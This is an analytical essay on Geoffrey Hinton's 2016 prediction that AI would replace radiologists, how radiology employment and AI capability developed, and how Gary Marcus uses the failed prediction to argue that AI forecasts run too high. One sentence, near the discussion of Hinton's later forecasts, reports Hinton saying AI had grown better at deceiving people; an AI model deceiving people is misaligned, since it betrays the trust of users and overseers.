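# Gary Marcus's use of Geoffrey Hinton's radiology prediction against AI forecasts

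## Hinton's 2016 prediction and what happened to radiology

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks won him the Turing Award and, in 2024, the Nobel Prize in Physics. In October 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because software would soon do better. Radiology has grown since then, and writers on AI often cite the prediction as a warning about experts who predict the end of a profession. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long criticised the claims of AI companies. Since at least 2019 he has cited Hinton's prediction as a reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI. How well it supports his argument depends on what Hinton said and which parts were wrong.

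Hinton had in mind deep learning, which he helped to develop. A deep-learning system is a network of many layers of simple computing units. Its builders give it examples, such as a hundred thousand chest X-rays labeled with their diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network's answers match the labels. Older software for mammograms relied on features that engineers picked by hand, such as the shape and margin of a lump. *Deep learning in breast imaging* explains that a deep network learns which features matter without expert input. The method drew wide attention in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a large margin, and reading scans looked like the same kind of problem.

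Radiologists read X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans and report what they find to the doctor treating the patient. Some also perform image-guided procedures. In the United States the training takes four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency (supervised work in a hospital) and one or two more years of specialisation, according to a resident writing in The New Republic. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's many tasks. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who read scans remotely presumably spend a much larger share of their time interpreting images.

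### What Hinton said

Hinton made the prediction on 27 October 2016 at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference held by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school. He was on a panel with three other machine-learning researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. He compared radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who is "already over the edge of the cliff" but hasn't looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" in five years, because a machine could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

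Retellings tend to omit that last sentence, though Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, an early response to the remark, included the ten-year figure. The omission affects how the prediction is scored, because the sentence moves the outer deadline from October 2021 to October 2026. Hinton hedged the date but gave no sign of doubting the outcome.

Nobody on stage objected. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the argument compelling at the time, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* points out that Sutton nods in the video. When the talk turned to how soon machines would hold natural conversations, Bengio did joke that "Serious scientists don't give timeline", according to an attendee's summary, Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017).

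Hinton's remarks contain three claims, and any one of them could prove right without the others. The first is that deep learning will do better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. This is a capability forecast, meaning a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. The second, that people should stop training radiologists, is advice. The third is the coyote comparison, which amounts to a displacement forecast, a prediction that AI will reduce the number of people working in a job, or their pay. Hinton only implied this forecast on the video and attached no number to it. The attendee at Synced reported a blunter version, that the jobs would be gone in five years, and described it as a joke Hinton often made. But the attendee also invited corrections to the summary, so the wording on the video should count for more.

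Gans similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether software could diagnose from images, but he was extrapolating when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because that depends on many other things, including what radiologists do in their jobs. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans later wrote with co-authors, listed five roles in medical imaging that would stay with people in the short and medium term, from choosing the image to overruling the machine. It left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

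### Jobs, pay and training places

The claim that AI would displace radiologists is the easiest to check. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group based in Minnesota, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 by 2025, a rise of 55%, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarises. Mayo has also adopted AI, and its radiologists work with more than 250 models, some of which its cardiologists also use.

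The national picture looks the same as that at one rich hospital, which might have been hiring doctors away from others. Mousa reports that head counts and salaries kept rising over the decade and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to the same account. In October 2024, the resident in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history and wrote that some centres were months behind on their imaging. In November 2026, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, still described radiologists as in demand and the San Francisco Bay Area as some 600 short of the technologists who operate the scanners.

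AI may have kept employment lower than it would otherwise have been, but a large effect seems unlikely given the vacancies. When hospitals can't fill their posts, the number of trained doctors limits employment.

Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, the second highest of any medical specialty and over 48% more than in 2015. She does not name the survey she used, and surveys of doctors' pay differ, so the rise is more reliable than the exact figure. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over those ten years, which leaves a real increase of roughly a tenth, a modest gain for a profession with record vacancies.

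*NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, by Marty Stempniak, reports that the American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. This is a forecast of supply, so it can't show how many radiologists hospitals will need, though commentators often cite it alongside the employment figures as further evidence against Hinton. Some managers think hospitals could start cutting radiologists today, including Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals and has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Katz in order to dispute his view.

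### Why most products look for one thing

Radiology could thrive even if software read scans better than any doctor, because hospitals may keep hiring radiologists due to the law, insurance or rising demand for scans. Judging how well the software reads scans therefore requires evidence other than radiologists' employment.

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. That is over a thousand radiology products, compared with perhaps 750 in late 2024, based on figures in The New Republic.

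The count is a poor measure of how much of radiology these models cover. Mousa explains that most of them detect a single finding in a single type of image. One model can detect lung nodules on a chest CT, but detecting broken ribs requires another. A radiologist who wanted AI help with even a modest share of a day's scans would have to switch between dozens of models and know what to use each one for. Hospitals can buy platforms that run many models together, but these produce a list of separate results, whereas a radiologist would describe the whole image.

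This follows from how developers build the models. They choose a finding, collect thousands of scans, have experts mark which ones show it, train a network on the marked scans and validate the result. For the next finding they start again. Each disease takes two or three years. In *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!", an engineer who worked on a bowel cancer model at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, wonders whether a lifetime would be enough to finish at that pace. Labelled examples are also plentiful only for common scans and common diseases. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of the imaging that American hospitals do. *Pillar-0*, a 2025 paper on broader models for radiology, likewise reports that current tools assist with "only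 a small fraction" of radiologists' tasks.

A second weakness is limited testing. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from another hospital, because hospitals use different machines and record information differently.

### Tests against radiologists

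Software soon matched radiologists at detecting single findings. In 2017, about a year after Hinton's prediction, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays.

Radiologists had a good reason to be unimpressed by results like that. Software for mammograms had also done well in early trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study had already examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002. Mousa recounts that doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Those programs were older and hand-built, but with newer ones too, success in laboratory tests does not guarantee better results in clinics, so a large randomised trial is stronger evidence than any number of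 benchmark scores.

Breast screening now has such a trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In the ordinary arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, the AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

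Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Headlines reported this as a 12% reduction. The difference could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase), and Gommers and colleagues claim that AI-supported screening was no worse. An earlier analysis, cited by Femtech Insider, found that it also required 44% less screen reading.

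One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without. This is strong evidence that the software can replace most second readings, but it isn't direct evidence about AI alone, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Enrolment began in April 2021, six months before Hinton's five-year deadline.

Screening involves one question and one type of image, but users can ask a general-purpose chatbot to interpret any scan. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, four radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult cases. Each case was a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with one definite diagnosis, which the reader had to name. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The team chose the cases to separate experts from novices, so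 the scores don't measure performance in routine work, and four radiologists is a small sample.

The gap then narrowed fast. In November 2025, Datta and colleagues tested Google's new model on the same 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% through the web interface and 57% through the programming interface. It recognised a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

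In 2026 the group released a second version with 200 cases and 16 models, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Readers had to state their confidence and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost as many, and abstaining lost none. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest model nearly matched the radiologists on plain accuracy, so most of the remaining gap comes from models being confident in wrong answers. The test didn't include the newest models, and scores have changed quickly, so the result may already be out of date.

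RADAR, the closest system yet to the one Hinton described, appeared in *Science* on 18 September 2026, about five weeks before the ten-year deadline. Developed by DAMO Academy and a university hospital in Zhejiang, it reads contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen and checks 18 anatomical structures for 146 findings. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, its developers avoided the labelling problem by training it on more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors had already written about them. The system first separates the organs and then matches each one to the sentences about it, much as a radiologist examines the abdomen one organ at a time.

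新智元 reports that RADAR reached an average AUC of 0.913 across 39,160 tests at the home hospital. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random scan with the condition than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At eight outside centres the average was about 0.895, a much smaller drop than the older models had.

The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, using scans from 300 patients. RADAR's average performance beat 23 of the 26, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The three who did slightly better were all among the 11 senior radiologists. With RADAR's help, the radiologists picked up about 10% more of the disease present and took 30.7% less time per case. The comparison left out the patients' symptoms, history and blood tests, which a radiologist would also know in practice.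 It also covers only one region of the body and one kind of scan.

### The three claims at five and ten years

The displacement forecast was wrong in October 2021 and wrong in October 2026. Employment rose and pay did not fall.

Following Hinton's advice would have had little visible effect for the first five years, because training is slow. If American hospitals had stopped taking residents when he spoke, those already in training would have continued to qualify until 2021, and the first missing class would have been 2022. By October 2026, five classes would be missing. At about a thousand places a year, that is roughly 5,000 radiologists lost to a profession that already could not fill its posts. In Hinton's defence, a student who started in 2017 will work into the 2050s, and nobody yet knows how that career will go. But he also said there were already plenty of radiologists, which was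 clearly not the case by 2024.

Whether Hinton was right about capability depends on what "do better than radiologists" means. If it means beating them at particular findings, he was right within five years, at least on test sets, and Knowable Magazine credits him with prescience on roughly this basis. If it means reading whatever a scan may show, across the range of scans that radiologists handle, he was wrong at five years, when hardly any product on the market attempted it. At ten years, AI had outperformed radiologists at this on abdominal CT, judging from the images alone, but no one had shown that it could do so across radiology as a whole.

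An even stronger interpretation is that scans would no longer need a radiologist. Gans takes the prediction this way, and Hinton himself summarized it in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) as saying that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That had not happened by either date. Higher average accuracy would not be enough to make radiologists unnecessary. In Knowable Magazine, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses, because people and machines make different mistakes.

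The middle reading fits Hinton's words best. He compared deep learning with radiologists, not just with their skill at spotting pneumonia, and his advice to stop training them makes no sense unless the software could interpret most of the images they do. By that standard, his five-year forecast was badly off. His ten-year forecast was also too short, but RADAR and the second RadLE test make the error look much smaller than it did in 2025.

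## Marcus's argument from the failed prediction

Marcus was already citing the prediction in 2019, about two years before the earlier of its two deadlines. He and Max Little, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Birmingham, wrote an opinion article about medical AI for the medical news site STAT. They put the number of radiologists replaced by AI at "approximately zero". Hundreds of start-ups were applying deep learning to scans, but the evidence that it worked came mostly from laboratories. Marcus and Little compared this to drug trials, where success in Phase 1, the first small test in people, does not guarantee success in Phase 3. They wanted doctors to keep checking the software's work.

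As an argument about medicine in 2019, this holds up well, because radiology was harder to automate than Hinton had made it sound. The argument doesn't depend on his having missed a deadline.

### From medical AI to Nobel laureates

In March 2022, five months after the five-year deadline, Marcus opened *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the science magazine Nautilus, with Hinton's coyote comparison and the remark that "not a single radiologist has been replaced". This time he criticised deep learning as a whole, arguing that it is a technique for recognising patterns, good enough for finding rabbit photos on a phone but not for work in which one mistake can kill. He doubted that bigger networks and more data would fix this. He wanted to combine networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables that ordinary software uses. He blamed Hinton for pushing symbols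 out of the field and used the radiology prediction as evidence about Hinton's judgement.

The failed prediction is weaker evidence for Marcus's claim that AI needs symbol manipulation. Slow progress on scans up to 2022 might mean that deep learning can't do the job, or only that nobody had yet trained a good enough network on enough scans. RADAR's results favour the second explanation.

Marcus graded the essay himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked the sentence about radiologists "Still true", which was fair. He was too generous to himself on driverless cars. He wrote that there was still no commercial rollout, but Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023.

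By 2025 Marcus was using the prediction against forecasts about AI in general. His newsletter post *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* nominated Hinton's line as the centrepiece of the imaginary hall. He put a newer line above it, that we should stop training scientists because AI will obviously do better than Nobel laureates within three years. Marcus explains further down that he made this line up as a composite, partly as a joke, and names three people who inspired it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written in October 2024 that AI could be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields as early as 2026. His co-founder Jack Clark expected systems to match or exceed Nobel laureates' intellectual abilities by late 2026 or early 2027. The physicist Max Tegmark had endorsed the idea and scolded his colleagues at MIT for not preparing.

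Marcus is open about the composite, but it makes the parallel look closer than it was. The lines he quotes from Amodei and Clark are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They contain no prediction about jobs and no call to stop training scientists, and jobs and training are where Hinton's statement was most clearly wrong. Amodei's "as early as" is also much more tentative than Hinton's "completely obvious".

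Marcus predicted in the post that AI would help scientists but was very unlikely to produce Nobel-calibre work on its own in the next few years. In November 2026, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called that proof "genuinely amazing" but still credited a mathematician's extensive guidance. In 2025 he also worried that the US government would use AI forecasts to justify cutting scientific institutions. There is a small precedent for this kind of damage in radiology, where the resident writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

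Marcus's most recent use of the prediction is about jobs in general. In *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, an April column for Fortune, Marcus (2026) told employers not to rush to replace their staff. His first reason was that experts have often been "wildly wrong", and his first example was Hinton. He wrote that "few if any radiologists have been replaced", a weaker claim than the earlier "not a single".

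The column's argument depends mostly on the other eight reasons. Some are about AI's uneven abilities and others about business, such as companies blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. One was out of date within months. Marcus cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, to show that agents could adequately complete fewer than 4.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

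### The argument in steps

Marcus has never set the argument out formally in these texts. This is a reconstruction, built to fit the way he has used the prediction since 2022:

1. A leader of the field made a confident prediction with a date on it.
2. The prediction failed.
3. It failed for reasons that recur across AI and still apply.
4. Other leaders' confident predictions failed in the same way.
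5. So people should discount the forecasts that AI leaders make now, both of what AI will be able to do and of which jobs it will replace.

Marcus is making a track-record argument, which is that a forecast deserves less trust because earlier forecasts by the same person or group failed. How much it proves depends on what "discount" means.

The weak conclusion is that a leader's confidence is poor evidence. Someone who hears that Amodei is sure of a date should judge his reasons instead of his confidence, and might settle on a later date or an earlier one. Supporting this conclusion takes little more than Hinton's case. Few people had better credentials for judging deep learning, and he was certain of the outcome, but he was wrong about the demand for radiologists.

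The strong conclusion is that leaders systematically overforecast, predicting more AI progress, or earlier progress, than occurs. Someone who accepts this should expect a development forecast for 2026 to come later, before looking at any other evidence. The conclusion requires a pattern of errors in one direction, so the claims about recurring reasons and other leaders' failures must also hold up.

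Marcus seems to hold the strong version. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, a post from March 2025, he saw "almost zero chance" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, would arrive within two to three years. One of his two reasons was that he had "learned to discount industry hype". He complained that Klein, a New York Times columnist, had left out the industry's long history of overpromising. He also explained that the industry should err toward optimism because companies can justify their valuations only if people believe AGI is close.

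That motive supports the strong conclusion better than the failed radiology prediction does, but it doesn't explain Hinton's prediction well. Although Hinton was working part-time for Google in 2016, telling people not to become radiologists seems an unlikely way to raise the company's share price.

Marcus's other reason for doubting Klein was his argument that current systems lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as reasoning reliably over abstractions and keeping track of individuals without inventing facts about them. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record, so rejecting the radiology example wouldn't refute it.

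### Five years or ten

Marcus quotes Hinton's deadline of "five years" in all four main texts, from STAT to Fortune, but each time he leaves out the sentence in which Hinton said it might take ten.

All four appeared before the ten years were up. The Fortune column's "decade later" was nine and a half years. Some people took the longer date seriously. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* treated the prediction as still testable and took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements for trained doctors.

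Now that October 2026 has passed, the omission doesn't change the verdict on jobs. Quoting Hinton in full would even help Marcus, because no one could then argue that Hinton was only a few years early. The omission matters more for capability, where Hinton's error looks much smaller at ten years than at five. A forecast that was too optimistic about timing is much weaker support for Marcus's view that deep learning has hit a wall.

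A bigger problem is that Marcus judges the prediction by counting how many radiologists AI has replaced, although the sentence he quotes is about deep learning doing "better than radiologists". That count doesn't measure how well software reads scans. Hinton invited this response by tying his claim to advice about training radiologists. But the count is a crude measure even of how much of radiologists' work AI has taken over. In the MASAI trial, AI took over the second reader's role for most mammograms, and Marcus's count wouldn't reflect that unless a hospital then cut a radiologist's job.

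### Why Marcus thinks it failed

Marcus claims that the radiology prediction failed for reasons that recur. His main support, and the reason he returns to most often, is that deep learning does badly on outliers, cases that differ a lot from the training examples. In the Nautilus essay he describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. He wrote that a network reading scans might misread dirt on the image that a radiologist would know to ignore. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* he makes the same complaint about driverless cars and generative AI, which produces text and pictures.

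The 2019 article described a related problem, in which a network learns the wrong thing from ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else with a fixed one. A network can tell from the image which machine took it, so it may learn to treat use of the portable machine as a sign of illness. It will then make mistakes at a hospital that uses a portable machine for everybody. This would help explain why many models lost accuracy when they moved to a new hospital.

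Both problems concern capability, and developers have made uneven progress on them. RADAR held up better at outside hospitals than earlier models, but the chatbots gave confident wrong answers in the second RadLE test, much as Marcus would have expected.

He also noted that the software lacked the patient's history. An emergency radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital told Marcus and Little that pneumonia on a chest X-ray can look the same as several other conditions, including cancer, so radiologists also consider the patient's fever, age, smoking history and blood tests. This objection is also about capability, but it looks easier to fix than trouble with outliers because it arose from developers giving the software of the time mostly images. Current chatbots can read text and images together.

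High stakes are different because they come from the work rather than the software. They protect jobs by slowing adoption, since hospitals will demand greater accuracy before they let software work alone. But if software came to miss fewer cancers than doctors do, the high stakes would become a reason to use it.

Marcus has also long stressed the gap between a good demonstration and a reliable product. In 2017 he told a seminar that 80% accuracy might be good enough for advertising but not for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations*. In the Hall of Fame post this became an "80:20 rule", under which handling 80% of driving, or of a scientific problem, is easy and the last 20% is often very hard. The 2017 figure refers to the share of correct answers and the later one to the share of a problem solved, and neither is a measurement.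 The older mammogram software fits the rule well, since it disappointed in clinics after good early trials. In MASAI, newer software got past the demonstration stage, though it did not work alone.

Apart from the high stakes, these reasons explain why the software wasn't good enough. Only the Fortune column gives a reason directly about jobs, that "tasks aren't jobs", and Marcus lists it separately from the radiology example. If radiologists kept their jobs mainly because the software was poor, better software would put those jobs at risk, but the jobs may be safe for longer if radiologists kept them because reading scans is only part of what they do. Marcus mostly gives the first explanation, which makes radiology a less comforting example for workers in other fields than his column suggests.

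### Musk's million robotaxis

Marcus's second entry in the Hall of Fame is Elon Musk, who said in April 2019 that he was "very confident" Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the following year. Musk expected more than a million of them on the road "next year for sure", within perhaps a year and three months.

No Tesla robotaxis were carrying passengers by the end of 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee riding in each car, and began offering some rides there without one in early 2026. In April 2026 Marcus still called fully autonomous vehicles, from any company, "a limited experiment" in a few fair-weather cities. The promise was due in 2020, so it failed regardless of how large Tesla's fleet is at the end of 2026.

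Musk's promise failed more clearly than Hinton's prediction. It had a number as well as a date, it concerned his own company's product, and he had already allowed for regulators withholding approval in some places. The main obstacle was that the cars couldn't drive safely enough without supervision, whereas Hinton's clearest error was about the demand for radiologists. They failed "in the same way" only in the loose sense that both were confident and much too early, though both also seem to have underestimated the work needed to turn a good demonstration into a reliable product.

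In the Fortune column, Marcus also cites Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who he says promised in 2012 that driverless cars would be ubiquitous by 2017. According to press reports at the time, Brin predicted only that ordinary people would be able to experience a self-driving car within five years. As with Hinton's ten years, Marcus's version is easier to refute than the original.

Marcus has kept track of Musk's repeated AI forecasts. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, from September 2026, he recalls that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk said that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as the old forecast with a later date, although the new one is more ambitious. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply. Repeated misses in one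 direction are better evidence of overforecasting than a single miss, and a good reason to add years to any date Musk gives. They are much weaker evidence about Amodei or Clark, who have different records.

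## Whether one failed prediction shows that AI forecasts run too high

How much one failed prediction counts against AI forecasts depends on how certain the forecaster was and how the critic came across the failure. Anyone who makes enough forecasts will get some of them wrong, so the obvious reply to Marcus is that a single miss is weak evidence.

### What one miss is worth

Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious", and a claim that deserves those words should almost never fail. Suppose calibrated forecasters, whose certainty matches how often they are right, are wrong on 5% of the claims they call completely obvious, while overconfident forecasters are wrong on 40%. If we pick one such claim at random from each of 100 calibrated and 100 overconfident forecasters, about 5 claims from the first group and 40 from the second will be wrong. Since 40 of those 45 wrong claims come from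 overconfident forecasters, finding that one randomly picked claim was wrong raises the probability that its forecaster is overconfident from 50% to 89%.

That is a large change, and it supports Marcus. When someone is certain and wrong, the error is strong evidence that the forecaster is overconfident, as long as nobody picked the claim because it failed.

Critics usually pick claims that failed. Suppose each forecaster has made ten such claims, with independent outcomes, and the critic searches all ten for a miss. A calibrated forecaster gets all ten right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the critic finds a miss about 40% of the time. An overconfident forecaster gets all ten right with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the critic finds a miss about 99.4% of the time. Among the same 200 people, the critic would find a miss for about 40 calibrated forecasters and 99 overconfident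 ones. The probability that a forecaster with a miss is overconfident is therefore 99 out of 139, or about 71%.

The drop from 89% to 71% is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when someone cites a case because of how it turned out. The distortion grows with the number of claims to choose from. With fifty claims, a miss would raise the probability only to 52%, because even calibrated forecasters would nearly always have at least one miss.

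Nobody has counted the things Hinton has called completely obvious, so we can't calculate an exact figure for him. Marcus was citing the prediction in 2019, before either deadline, so he didn't choose it knowing the final result. One person's claims about one technology also tend to fail together. If all ten were either right or wrong together, searching through them would turn up a miss no more often than drawing one at random, and the answer would go back to 89%. But Marcus also uses the case against AI leaders in general, and for that purpose the claims he could choose from include every confident claim any of them has made.

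Even a failed prediction drawn at random would only show overconfidence, which means being wrong more often than one's stated certainty allows, in either direction. Marcus's strong conclusion is about overforecasting, and a critic of hype has no reason to look for forecasts that were too low. Suppose two forecasters each have ten independent misses, and each miss has an 80% chance of being too high for the first forecaster and a 20% chance for the second. The critic will almost certainly find an example of hype in the first record, but will also have an 89% chance of finding one in the second. If a record is equally likely to belong to either forecaster, finding an example in it raises the probability that it belongs to the first only from 50% to 53%.

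### Hinton's other forecasts

In the Nautilus essay of March 2022, Marcus listed two more of Hinton's claims as hype. One, reported by the Guardian in 2015, was that Google, where Hinton then worked, was "on the verge" of producing algorithms that could reason logically, hold a natural conversation and even flirt. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than nine months after the essay appeared, and chatbots can now do all three. Hinton's forecast was too optimistic about timing, by about seven years. But Marcus wrote in 2022 that machines were still a long way from genuinely understanding language, and readers who took this to mean that natural conversation was far off soon turned out to be too pessimistic.

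The other was Hinton's remark to MIT Technology Review in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Hinton gave no date by which this would happen, so the prediction remains open and may never be possible to score. Marcus left out Hinton's statement in the same interview that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs.

Hinton's later statements suggest that he had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2023 he told CBS News that until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. If he was right to change his mind, his old estimate put it too far away. The 20 years in his new estimate run until 2043, so that estimate is still unsettled. In December 2025 he said on CNN that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought" since he left Google in 2023, especially at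 reasoning and at deceiving people (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). He also forecast that within a few years AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

Hinton overestimated progress in particular uses of AI in the 2010s and has apparently underestimated general progress since then. We have only his word for the underestimates, and someone warning the public about AI has a reason to stress how fast it is moving. Still, this mixed record doesn't support adding years to all his forecasts.

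### Forecasts that researchers scored

Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, and then scoring all of them, avoids the selection effect. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports.

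Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. On average, experts had given the outcomes that occurred a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were most surprised by the Olympiad, where AI reached gold level in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

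Better language models raised all four results, so this is closer to one big surprise than four separate ones. But the participants overestimated progress on another technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and people's estimates of long-term risks, so comparing track records from this tournament does little to settle arguments about the distant future.

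A second set of forecasts came from people whom Marcus might suspect of hype. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected predictions about 2025 from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. The answers came in between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

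| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
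| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts overestimated one benchmark, underestimated two and were almost exactly right on the others. They had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and it had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Their worst underestimate was financial, as the companies earned nearly twice the forecast. They overestimated public concern, which some of them had expected to surge as AI took jobs. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

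The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a panellist and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the panel's forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that most panellists thought AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Models passed that mark in April. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

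Repeated surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the dates they expected for human-level AI were one to five decades earlier than in the previous year's survey, depending on the question. That shift doesn't test their forecasts against events, but a survey from December 2024 allows something closer to a test. As Todd recounts, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

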